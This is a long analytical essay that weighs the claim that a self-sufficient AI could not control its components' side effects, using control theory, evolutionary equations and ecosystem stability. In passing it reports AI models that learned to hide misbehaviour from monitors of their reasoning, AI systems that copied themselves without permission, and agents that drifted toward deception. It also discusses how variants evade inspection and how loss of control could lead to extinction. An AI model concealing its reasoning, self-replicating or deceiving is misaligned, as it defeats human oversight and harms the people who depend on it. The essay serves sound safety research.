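The theorem assumes that the controller knows the system's gains and can act on every growing direction. It also covers only information, so a controller with plenty of data can still fail if its actuators are too weak.

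### How late a correction can arrive

A controller can have all the information it needs and still act too late. Suppose a deviation grows exponentially and the controller applies a correction proportional to an earlier value of the deviation. According to textbook control theory, the controller can stabilize the system only if the growth rate multiplied by the delay is less than 1.

A deviation that doubles every ten days grows at a rate of about 0.069 per day, so the total delay for sensing, deciding and acting must stay below 1/0.069, or about 14 days. In that time the deviation grows to 2.7 times its original size. With a delay of 20 days, no strength of correction works, because a weak correction doesn't stop the growth and a strong one overshoots and causes growing swings.

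The longest permissible delay is about 1.44 doubling times at any growth rate. If a harmful kind of hardware doubled in number every month, the limit would be about 43 days, so quarterly inspections would come too late. If harmful code doubled every hour, the limit would be 87 minutes.

The limit applies only to proportional correction. A controller that predicts where the deviation will be when the correction arrives can cope with a longer delay, but it needs an accurate model and must be able to make much stronger corrections. If disturbances double every ten days and corrections take 30 days to arrive, every new disturbance grows eightfold before any correction reaches it. After 100 days without correction, it would be about a thousand times as large.

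Disturbances can also come in bursts. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which disturbances build up and break loose like avalanches on a sandpile. In the model, the regulator returns to its set point only if enough time passes between avalanches.

### Errors that move elsewhere, and loops that interact

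Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a limit that applies even when a controller has good information and acts quickly. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by a factor that depends on the disturbance's frequency, or how fast it varies. If a system is stable without control, and each correction takes at least one step to act, the logarithm of this factor averages zero over all frequencies. A controller that halves disturbances over half the frequency range must therefore double them, on average, over the other half.

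In an unstable system, a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them more at others than it would in a stable system. At each frequency, the controller multiplies disturbances by some factor, and the average of log₂ of that factor over all frequencies equals the same sum that appears in the data-rate theorem. For a single growing direction with a gain of 2, the average is 1. If the controller halves disturbances over half the frequencies, it must multiply them by eight over the rest, because −1 and 3 average to 1.

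The Bode integral, as engineers call this rule, supports the idea that a controller can't eliminate every error. But the designer can choose whether the errors fall mainly on slow or fast changes. For example, a designer can make a heating system react strongly to slow changes in the weather and accept that it will slightly exaggerate some quick draughts, which is a good trade if draughts are small and brief. Much of what people need from their surroundings, such as a stable climate and fertile soil, changes slowly, so it is easier to protect. The exact balance holds only for linear systems whose behavior doesn't change over time, whereas a learning AI is nonlinear and its behavior changes as it learns.

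The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which two systems, each stable alone, remain stable when each one's output feeds into the other. A system's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. If the two gains multiply to less than 1, the combination is stable. For example, gains of 0.8 and 1.1 multiply to 0.88, so the combination is stable. Gains of 0.8 and 1.5 multiply to 1.2, so the theorem offers no guarantee. The combination may still be stable, because the effects might oppose each other, as in a balancing loop.

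The theorem sets a stricter limit on each effect when each component affects more of the others. If each of 101 components affects all 100 others equally, the theorem requires each effect to have a gain below 0.01. With 1,001 components, the limit is 0.001. The ecologist Robert May found a related threshold for large ecosystems. This is one of the better theoretical reasons to worry about an AI with a huge number of interacting parts. But if each component affects only five others, a gain below 0.2 is enough, whether there are a hundred components or a billion. The danger therefore depends on how densely the components interact. Designers can influence this, but components may also affect one another through shared air, heat or power supplies in ways no designer intended.

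Work on AI agents has only begun to use these tools. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats a language model's mistakes as a disturbance from outside the control loop. Standard theorems then show that the system stays bounded as long as the mistakes are bounded. That result is less helpful if the mistakes depend on the loop's past behavior, as they would in an AI that learns from its own effects. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the AI's memory and learning inside the loop and calculates a "stability budget" in real time. It leaves systems of several interacting agents to future work, although Landry and Ellen's argument is about interacting components.

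### Why incomplete control may still be sufficient

Ellen supports his premise by arguing that selection acts on every physical effect of the components, while the AI can control only some of them. He adds that the share it can control shrinks as it gains components.

A controller can succeed without controlling every effect of the system it steers. A ship's autopilot ignores almost all of the ship's physical effects, including its wake, noise and exhaust heat, but it keeps the ship on course because it measures the heading and can correct it with the rudder. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, failing to control every effect is not a loss of control, because controlling every effect was never an attainable goal.

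Suppose that an AI's activities affect a million independent directions in its surroundings, and that disturbances die out in all but three of them, where they grow by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.1 per step. By the data-rate theorem, the controller needs about 1.7 bits per step. Even if disturbances in all million directions grew by 1% per step, it would need only about 14,400 bits per step, which a very slow internet connection could carry in a second. Limited information capacity alone is therefore unlikely to prevent the AI from controlling the disturbances. Placing the right sensors and building actuators that can push back in a million different directions would be much harder.

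The shrinking share is also the wrong measure, because control can become sufficient even as the share falls. Suppose an AI has a million kinds of effect and controls 10,000 of them, or 1%. It then grows until it has ten million kinds and controls 20,000, or 0.2%. If 15,000 kinds are dangerous in both cases, the AI at first controls too few to cover them all, but after growing it may cover them all. To reach Ellen's conclusion, we would have to know how the number of dangerous effects changes as the AI grows.

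Landry and Ellen reply that nobody knows in advance which effects will matter, and that a system that learns keeps changing them. In ordinary engineering, engineers learn from each accident about a factor they had overlooked, so fewer remain to be discovered. An AI that constantly redesigns itself would, on their argument, produce new ones indefinitely. In the comments under Petillo's summary, a defender of the argument cites a Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had tightened their procedures after two earlier crashes. The defender argues that failures come from places nobody thought to look, and that adding more control procedures does not reveal those places.

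Control theorists have solved part of this problem. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) gives conditions for a controller that knows the system's properties only approximately, and *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) does something similar for keeping an uncertain system within a chosen set of states. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits is enough even when the growth factor varies at random and has no upper limit. But in all of these cases the controller knows which variables to watch, and only their behavior is uncertain. An AI whose new ventilation software dried out farmland that no sensor covered may not know that it should watch the farmland.

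According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping a nonlinear system near one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve all three in a linear system. Showing that an AI handles small disturbances well is therefore weak evidence that it could recover from a large one.

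The reply is right that existing theorems can't certify a self-sufficient AI as safe, but it doesn't show that the AI must fail. A controller can manage without knowing every cause in advance. It can monitor and correct the air, water and soil directly, or it can use crude actions, such as shutting down every factory in a region where crops are failing. But a harmful change may show up only after it has become irreversible, and the AI would have to be willing and able to shut down its own factories.

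In the Boeing case, control was incomplete, and a passenger could have died. But American regulators then grounded similar aircraft for inspection, which was a crude but effective correction. Ellen could fairly respond that the regulators were outside the system, and that a self-sufficient AI would have no such people to rely on.

### Yampolskiy's arguments that AI is uncontrollable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reaches a conclusion close to Landry and Ellen's by a different route. He asks whether people can control an AI that is smarter than they are, whereas Landry and Ellen ask whether such an AI can control its own parts. He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger tells it to stop:

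- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is good for the passenger and stops at a gym without being asked.

Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", then obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means obeying, so the AI cannot follow the order. He objects to delegated control on the grounds that an AI acting on what people would want if they were wiser is no longer controlled by people as they are. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

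These arguments show that perfect control is impossible, as Yampolskiy set out to prove. He thinks safety requires perfect control because, where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But failing to follow a self-contradictory order is not in itself dangerous. A car that couldn't follow the order "Disobey!" could still stop at every red light. In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Brcic rate the uncontrollability result as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and note that the proof would apply equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. Since people control themselves well enough for most purposes, the proof must concern a stricter kind of control than safety requires.

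Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from many other fields. One is Ashby's observation that a controller that works only from errors can never be perfect, because removing the error completely would leave it no signal to act on. For example, the temperature of a room with a thermostat always swings slightly. Yampolskiy also argues from Conant and Ashby's theorem that people can't control a superintelligent system because they can't model one. That argument relies on the strong reading of the theorem, which the proof does not support.

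Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior, such as being harmful. He considers the objection that engineers don't need to judge every possible program, because they can design one whose safety they can check. He replies that only about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates, there would be a 91% chance that the first general AI came from someone else and was in effect an arbitrary program. This is a rough guess based on conference attendance, and it is a prediction about what people will do, whereas the theorem is about what is impossible. A program also isn't arbitrary just because its designers don't specialize in safety.

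In a later interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into numbered premises, Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, as Ellen does. He says permanent safety would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a self-modifying AI could always store parts of its code in its surroundings. Hidden code is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the AI. The demand for zero bugs is too strong, because many bugs are harmless and a well-designed system can contain the effects of others. For the comparison with perpetual motion to hold, there would have to be a law that rules out permanent safety as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. Ashby did compare his own law to the conservation of energy, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, but he hoped that knowing the limit would help people find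 better strategies for complex systems.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results based on logic, such as Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also ask how well, short of perfectly, people would need to predict a superhuman AI. They list the claim that people could not interrupt an intelligent agent as unproven and dependent on limited assumptions.

Their survey also contains a new result relevant to an AI made of many copies. Suppose a self-interested AI is accidentally duplicated, or its connected parts lose contact and become separate agents. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that neither copy can then perfectly control the other, because each wants the same scarce resource for itself. The result gives some support to the worry that an AI's parts might stop working together, but it depends on each copy valuing only its own success. If each copy instead values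 the success of all copies, Brcic and Yampolskiy say, the copies can stay aligned, provided they can recognise one another and keep out impostors.

### Safety by restriction

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that the abilities that make a general AI useful, such as creativity and lifelong learning, also make near-total control impossible in principle. He proposes aiming instead for behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Whether "almost always" is good enough depends on whether each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure.

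*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. A gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program by refusing any program that its rules fail to certify, provided that the rules are sound, but it will also refuse some safe ones. *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes a similar approach for physical systems, in which a safety filter checks each command from a language model and keeps the system within a safe set of states. Both methods give up some usefulness to avoid having to understand everything the AI might do, and both depend on someone having described the dangers correctly.

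*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) presents a theorem that people can keep the final say over an AI without proving that it is always right. The theorem requires that people authorise every irreversible action, control the release of critical resources and approve any expansion. These conditions would restrain a runaway loop even if nobody understood its causes, because components can't multiply without resources. However, a self-sufficient AI by definition obtains its own resources and expands without people. The theorem therefore gives people a good reason to keep those powers, but it doesn't help them if they have already lost them.

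### What either side would have to show

Mitchell Porter objected to Ellen that one could easily describe a simple world in which an intelligent system controls its own side effects. The data-rate theorem supplies many such worlds. Ellen replied that a critic must first show that selection in the real world is simple enough for the AI to model and correct. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims that control is impossible, since they have to rule out every possible design. Ellen is right, though, that anyone who decides to build such an AI should have to show it is controllable.

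To prove their claim, Landry and Ellen would have to derive how dangerous effects multiply as an AI grows. Ten times as many components can carry about ten times as many sensors and processors. Control keeps pace if the number of dangerous growing directions also rises tenfold, but falls behind if that number rises with the number of possible pairs of components, which goes up about a hundredfold. The second case can't happen in a linear system, because the number of growing directions never exceeds the number of variables. They would therefore have to derive this faster growth from nonlinear effects, or from learning that keeps adding new variables. The derivation would have to hold even for an AI that limited how many of its parts could interact, and it would have to rule out crude corrections, such as a fixed limit on total energy use.

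To show that a particular AI was safe, someone would need a list of the conditions people depend on, a sensor for each condition, and corrections that are strong enough and arrive within the permitted delay. They would also need evidence about dangers not on the list. If ten such dangers appeared each year and the AI took two years to find each one, about twenty would be active and unnoticed at any time. That might be tolerable if each danger doubled once a decade, but not if each doubled every month.

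The control system would also have to keep working for as long as the AI existed. To keep the total chance of failure below 1% over Ellen's 500 years, the average chance per year would have to be at most about 0.002%. Since the control system's sensors, processors and actuators are also components that the AI copies and replaces, this figure would have to include the chance that selection gradually weakens them.

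## Whether selection would favour side effects that spread the components

Landry and Ellen's third premise is that the side effects of AI components would gradually come to supply what the components need. They rely on selection to bring this about, since nobody would plan it. Biologists have equations for when selection can change a population and how fast. These equations apply to anything that copies itself. A generation can be any round of copying and replacement, from an hour for code to several years for a factory.

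### What selection requires

According to a standard definition by the biologist Richard Lewontin, selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants leave more copies than others, and that the copies resemble their originals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that none of these conditions depends on DNA or living tissue. The ventilation software in the AI's factories meets all three. It comes in two versions, the version that dries the surrounding air leads to more new factories, and those factories receive a copy of it.

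The conditions also limit which side effects can spread. In that example, each version was common in its own region, so the dry air mostly helped factories that ran the drying version. Suppose instead that every region has equal numbers of both. Dry air then speeds up the growth of all factories equally, and each version keeps its half share. If drying also slows a factory's own growth by 1%, the drying version slowly disappears, even though every factory benefits from the dry air.

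Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make the same point about AI that helps people. If all competing lines of AI share the benefits of that help, the benefits can't by themselves favour the line that provides it. Many changes that would suit hardware, such as a less corrosive atmosphere, would spread around the whole planet. Selection favours components for causing such a change only if the benefit stays close to them.

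Landry and Ellen's conclusion could still hold even if selection did not favour planetary changes. Components that multiply faster for some local reason would also give off more waste heat, whether or not the heat helps them. But the damage would then come from growth in general, and might harm the components too.

### Selection and redesign in one equation

In 1972 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection from every other cause of change. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a starting point for a theory of AI systems that design their successors. In slightly simplified notation, it is

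change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is any measurable trait, f is the number of copies an individual leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. This is the selection term. The remaining term, which Harris calls the mutation term, compares the copies' trait, z′, with that of their originals, and gives more weight to originals that left more copies. In an AI that rewrites its own parts, this term would consist largely of deliberate changes, so "redesign term" is a better name here.

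Suppose that half of an AI's factories run the drying software (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). Each drying factory leads to 1.1 new factories, and each of the others leads to 1. The drying share among the new factories is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, so the selection term is +2.4 percentage points. If the AI rewrites 5% of the drying copies before they go into service, the share falls by 2.6 points to 49.8%. The drying version declines although selection favours it, because the redesign term is larger.

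Landry and Ellen expect selection to outweigh redesign for effects that the AI cannot detect, while their critics expect the opposite. One reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed* argued that intelligent engineering already works much faster than selection. The arithmetic supports this. With a 10% growth advantage, selection can shift a variant's share by at most about 2.4 percentage points in a generation, whereas a single software update can change every copy at once.

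Ellen replied that engineering is fast but narrow. People developed the camera far more quickly than evolution produced the eye, but a camera does not clean or heal itself. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), he argues that because selection can act on every physical effect, control can't beat it everywhere, even if evolution seems "dumber".

However, selection acts more weakly on each effect when it acts on so many at once. If 10,000 independent effects contribute equally to how many copies a component leaves, each one's correlation with that number can be at most 0.01. A little redesign would then be enough to reverse the trend in any one effect, provided the AI knows the effect exists. Redesign should therefore outweigh selection on the effects the AI knows about, but selection could still prevail on the rest, so both sides may be right about different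 effects.

### How much removal is enough

Suppose that a harmful variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that the ordinary version leaves, and that inspectors remove or repair a fraction c of the variant's copies in each generation. The variant spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1

With s = 0.1, removing 9% of the copies leaves a growth factor of 1.1 × 0.91 = 1.001, so the variant still grows slightly. Removing 10% leaves 0.99, so it shrinks.

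| Growth advantage s | Removal needed per generation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Inspectors who catch a tenth of the copies in every generation can hold back a variant with a 10% advantage. But if a program multiplies tenfold before each inspection, they would have to catch 90% of its copies.

If nobody can detect the variant, c is zero. Suppose there is one copy of the variant for every million ordinary ones and s is again 0.1. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the two are equally common after about 145 generations, because 1.1¹⁴⁵ is about a million. The variant remains below 1% of the population for about the first 96 generations.

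It takes six days to go through 145 generations if each lasts an hour, and 145 years if each lasts a year. The longer figure is consistent with Landry's estimate of less than 500 years until extinction. If the advantage is only 1%, however, parity takes nearly 1,400 generations. Landry and Ellen give no measured value for s, so the estimate has little support and could be much too long for code and much too short for factories.

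A useful variant can also disappear by chance while it is rare. If each copy makes a random number of new copies, averaging 1.1, a single new copy has about an 18% chance of starting a lineage that lasts. These losses slow selection but don't stop it in an AI that keeps producing new variants.

### Whether error correction favours what it misses

Ellen argues that error correction makes the problem worse because it removes the variants whose harmful effects it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to grow. He concludes that it selects for variants that escape it, and that the same applies to any method for updating the error correction.

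The formula above can test this. Suppose a visible variant with a 20% advantage and a hidden one with a 10% advantage each start at one in a million. Without inspection, the visible variant becomes as common as the ordinary version after about 76 generations and eventually displaces everything else, including the hidden variant. If inspectors remove 30% of its copies in each generation, its growth factor falls to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and it dies out. The hidden variant then becomes as common as the ordinary version after about 145 generations.

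Ellen is right that inspection can decide which variant wins, and that the winner is then one the inspectors can't see. But inspection also nearly doubled the time before either variant took over, and a hidden variant with no growth advantage of its own would stay at one in a million despite inspection. To spread, a variant must therefore multiply well and stay hidden until it is common.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing recent work on AI evolution, compares attempts to control AI reproduction with antibiotics and pesticides. It says that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that enable escape. An experiment cited by Lo and Zhao provides some evidence from AI training. Developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to conceal it instead of giving it up. In Lo and Zhao's own model,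 selection favours real compliance only if penalties are strong enough to deter bad behaviour but too weak to make evasion the better strategy.

The inspectors can also change what they look for. Suppose they can't identify the drying software but notice failed harvests once it runs in 1% of factories. About 48 generations remain before parity, and removing slightly more than 9% of the copies each generation from then on would reverse its growth. They could do this without understanding the software, by closing factories wherever crops are failing. A side effect large enough to threaten human survival is hard to hide indefinitely, so the argument is most convincing for harm that goes unnoticed until it is irreversible.

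Boudry points out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, after centuries of effort. The comparison is discouraging, but people can survive without eradicating a harmful variant if it stays rare.

### What exact copying protects

Another reply to Ellen is that an AI could prevent its software from varying at all. It could give each file a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost always changes if the contents do. A 256-bit checksum misses about one random error in 10⁷⁷. If 10²⁰ files became corrupted every second for ten billion years, the chance of missing even one would be about 3 in 10⁴⁰. Many copies of the AI could also keep checking one another's complete software and shut down any copy that had changed.

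Living things have weaker protection against copying errors. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of up to one per ten billion DNA letters, even after cells proofread and repair the copy. At that rate, a human genome of about three billion letters would gain roughly one new error in every three copies.

Ellen answers that methods for repairing flipped bits do not extend to more ambiguous errors, citing viruses that run on top of working software, false output from neural networks, and unexpected interactions between machines in an automated factory. A checksum can show only that a file matches an original, not that the original is safe. Newly learned code has no earlier original to match. A new chip may pass every test and still differ physically from the last one. Old code can also have new effects when the AI connects it to different parts. The drying version of the ventilation software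 could spread even if both versions passed every checksum.

The reply therefore deals with random corruption of stored software, which need not be a source of variation, and this is a substantial protection. Ellen expects selection to eliminate an AI's safety system because the system slows growth, but selection can do this only if some components lack the system or have a weaker version. An AI that copied its safety software exactly, and let nothing run without it, would block the most direct route to losing it. The AI would still be exposed to variants that pass every check, and it couldn't keep learning if it froze all its code.

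Exact copying that preserves a safety system would also preserve a harmful variant that nobody had detected. Harris shows that when AI systems redesign themselves in large steps, their average success at reproducing need not rise and can fall towards zero, because a successful system may design poor successors. If every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, and reproductive success has an upper limit, the population instead converges on the most successful design it can reach.

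Other readers suggested redundant safeguards, such as a hundred layers of defence that monitor and replace one another. If each layer independently misses 10% of harmful variants, ten layers miss only one in ten billion. But if one variant in a thousand causes harm that no layer can measure, even a hundred layers will miss it. Redundancy helps when a safeguard breaks, but it helps detect harm that existing layers can't measure only if the added layers use different sensors.

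### A single AI, self-restraint and shutdown

Selection needs a population, so some readers have objected that a single AI without rivals would have nothing to compete with. Defenders of the argument reply that the AI's parts would form a population. Cancer cells compete with healthy cells in the same body, and some stretches of DNA copy themselves within a genome without helping the organism.

People survive as a species partly because a cancer normally dies with its patient. A single worldwide AI would have no such barrier. If it had a 1% chance each year of being overrun by its own parts, the chance over a century would be 63%. If there were a hundred separate AIs with the same risk, about one would be overrun each year, and the rest could shut it down and replace it. But separate AIs might also compete with one another, which the single AI was supposed to avoid. A single AI could instead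 divide itself into sealed sections, though they would still share the planet's air and heat.

Mitchell Porter argued that an intelligent system can restrain itself deliberately. He gave the examples of Hindus who refuse to eat cows and of toilet training, in which nearly every child learns to control a bodily urge. Selection can't erode this control, because each generation learns it again and failure to learn it isn't inherited. If training fails for 1% of children, whoever their parents are, then 1% of every generation is untrained, no matter how many children the untrained have.

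An AI could similarly retrain or test every new component before it went into service, and use checksums to protect the software that did the training. Such self-restraint would be more reliable than a custom that parents pass on to their children. But it applies only to behavior that someone has identified as harmful. The AI could not train its factories to stop drying out farmland if it didn't know they were doing it.

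An AI with good goals might also accept Landry and Ellen's argument and shut itself down. One reader compared such an AI to a villager who learns he is about to become a werewolf and kills himself to save the village. Landry objects, as Ellen did to a similar suggestion, that this assumes the AI would keep its goals. But the AI would need to keep them only until it understood the danger. In the example with a 10% advantage, more than 99% of the components are still unchanged after 90 generations, so an AI that worked out the danger in advance would have time to act.

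Whether an AI could shut itself down depends on how far it had spread. An AI inside one laboratory could tell its developers and stop. If an AI with ten billion components worldwide shut down 99.99% of them, a million would remain, and these would tend to be the hardest to shut down. Another developer might also build an AI that did not stop. Ellen adds that nobody should risk all life on Earth on the hope that an AI built under commercial competition would understand the argument and switch itself off. That is a good reason not to build a self-sufficient AI, but it does not show that every such AI would fail to stop.

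### Blind selection and domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a better-known argument that selection would turn AI against people. He expects companies and militaries to adopt whichever AI agents compete best. He argues that an agent that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better, even if it rarely breaks the law. Over many generations, he expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and selfish, and he thinks millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

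In Hendrycks's argument, selection acts on how agents behave, mainly through the choices of the organisations that use them, whereas in Landry and Ellen's it acts on every physical effect of the components, including effects that no one chose or noticed. Ellen lists it as a mistake to treat evolution as "some kind of selection for selfishness amongst competing agents". An objection to Hendrycks may therefore not apply to their argument.

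Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs became meek and obedient because breeders tended to kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses the broad definition of selection to show that it will happen, and then predicts selfishness from a narrower kind, blind selection, in which no one chooses the parents. They compare today's AI to a domesticated species because people control its reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not compete in the wild to produce GPT-5.

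Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make AI more dangerous. Airlines and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its developers understand it less well, but answer that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing about genes.

That answer also shows the limits of domestication. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. People discover such a fault when they eat the potatoes, but they might not discover a side effect that appears far away or decades later. The two philosophers also quote Darwin's similar point that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. This is close to Ellen's claim that selection reaches effects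 that control cannot. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight.

A self-sufficient AI would no longer be domesticated, because people would not control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way would be a grave danger. But they think a superintelligent AI would plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is plausible for traits the AI cares about and can measure, but planning in one area doesn't end blind selection in others. For example, farmers control the breeding of their livestock, but bacteria in those animals still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

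### Recent work on selection among AI systems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in open surroundings without such control. Boudry welcomed the distinction but argued that the paper overstates how close the dangerous scenario is.

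In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeding can also go wrong, because developers have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They say these abilities did not result from evolution but make a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible.

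The history of domestication supports both sides to some extent. The HUN-REN centre notes that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence would make them better at deceiving people and escaping. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that have returned to the wild, says that domestication "is not always a one-way process", but that it can make organisms less able to thrive in nature. AI systems selected to work in data centres that people maintain may likewise be poor at surviving without that support.

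Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls. The growth advantage s and the removal rate c would be useful starting points. An auditor could measure how quickly variants of an AI agent spread across a company's servers and count how many the company finds and removes each month.

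Redesign does not always favour people either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents based on language models competed for bids and revised their own strategies. Without guidance towards honesty, they drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still work. In one case, an agent began to win bids although its abilities had not changed. This self-revision belongs in the redesign term of Price's equation. So even if redesign outweighs selection, it can produce harmful traits when its aim is to win.

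Harris reaches a related result for systems whose computing resources depend on human judgment. If deceiving the judges gets a system more resources, evolution favours both ability and deception. He suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead. This would reduce the reward for deceiving people, but it would not help with side effects the tasks do not measure.

Lo and Zhao describe how selection could favour AI that helps people. Copies of an AI often share software and computers, so one fault can disable many at once, and people then decide which systems to restore. Suppose such a failure happens every tenth generation. A line of AI that devotes everything to copying itself grows by 20% in each ordinary generation, but only a tenth of it survives the failure. After ten generations, it has shrunk to 1.2⁹ × 0.1, or 52% of its original size. Another line uses some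 of its resources to help people and grows by only 15%, but people restore enough of it that half survives. After ten generations, it has grown to 1.15⁹ × 0.5, or 176% of its original size.

This advantage lasts only while people can tell which systems have helped them and the AI needs their help to recover. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection stops favouring helpfulness once the AI's ability to restore itself is large enough relative to people's ability to restore it. Safety measures that people impose from outside do not solve this, because the good behavior they produce can erode after people lose control. Even when selection favours some helpful behavior, there may be too little of it for people to survive.

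The model gives a more hopeful result for an AI that cannot restore itself at all. If such an AI harms people, it also loses the help it needs after failures, so its own numbers fall and the harm decreases. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this balancing loop, which a self-sufficient AI would not have, prevents the AI from driving the human population to zero.

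## Runaway change in ecosystems and in the Earth's history

Living things copy themselves, vary and alter their surroundings, as the parts of a self-sufficient AI would. They have done so for more than three billion years, so we can check how often the side effects of growth have led to runaway change, how fast it happened and what ended it.

### Whether more parts make a system less stable

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes how Robert May overturned the view, held by most ecologists before the 1970s, that complexity made an ecosystem more stable. Those ecologists reasoned that if one species disappeared from a dense web, the others would have more ways to adjust. In 1972, May imagined an ecosystem in balance, where chance determines which species affect one another, how strongly, and whether each effect is helpful or harmful.

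Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate May's condition. A large ecosystem of this kind returns to balance after a small disturbance only if

σ√(SC) < 1

Here S is the number of species, σ is the typical strength of an effect, and C is the connectance, the chance that a given species affects another. The 1 is the rate at which each species would return to its usual numbers if it were alone.

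With a strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1, an ecosystem of 100 species is stable, because each species is affected by about ten others and 0.3 × √10 is 0.95, which is below 1. With 200 species, 0.3 × √20 is 1.34, which is above 1, so the ecosystem is unstable. The limit is 111 species. But 200 species could be stable if the connectance fell to 0.05, because each would again have about ten partners.

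May's condition contains a square root because helpful and harmful effects partly cancel, so twenty partners have only about 1.4 times the combined effect of ten. The small-gain theorem is stricter because it covers the worst case, in which all the effects reinforce each other. With ten partners, it requires each effect to be below 0.1, while May's condition allows effects up to 0.32.

In the unstable case with 200 species, the fastest-growing disturbance grows by about 40% in the time a lone species would take to recover from about two-thirds of a deviation. May's condition doesn't show where this growth ends, because it applies only to small deviations. In a real ecosystem, species might die out until few enough remained to be stable.

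Allesina and Tang found that the limit depends heavily on the kind of interaction. If every interacting pair consists of a predator and its prey, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75, which allows about 840 species at the same strength and connectance. If the two species in every pair either compete or help each other, the limit falls to 0.61, which allows about 41. The difference comes from the loop within each pair. More prey lead to more predators, which reduce the prey, so the loop is balancing. Two species that help each other form a reinforcing loop, and so do two competitors, because a species that weakens its rival then faces less competition from it.

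They also found that arranging the predators and prey in a realistic food web made the system less stable, as did having a large share of weak interactions. Both findings contradict common beliefs about what keeps nature stable.

Large ecosystems exist, so May's condition can't mean that complexity always destroys them. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) attributes the condition's lasting influence to how it directs attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable. For example, interactions may weaken as species are added. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) mentions evidence of this from microbial communities, but describes the link between diversity and stability as unresolved.

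Allesina and Tang point out that their conditions apply to any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, and so in principle to machines. A growing AI would not be at an equilibrium, and its designers would not connect its parts at random. Still, the finding about pairs is useful. Factories whose dry air slows corrosion in neighbouring factories help one another, which is destabilising. Inspection programs that became more numerous whenever they found more faulty components would act like predators and make a large system more stable.

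### How cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere

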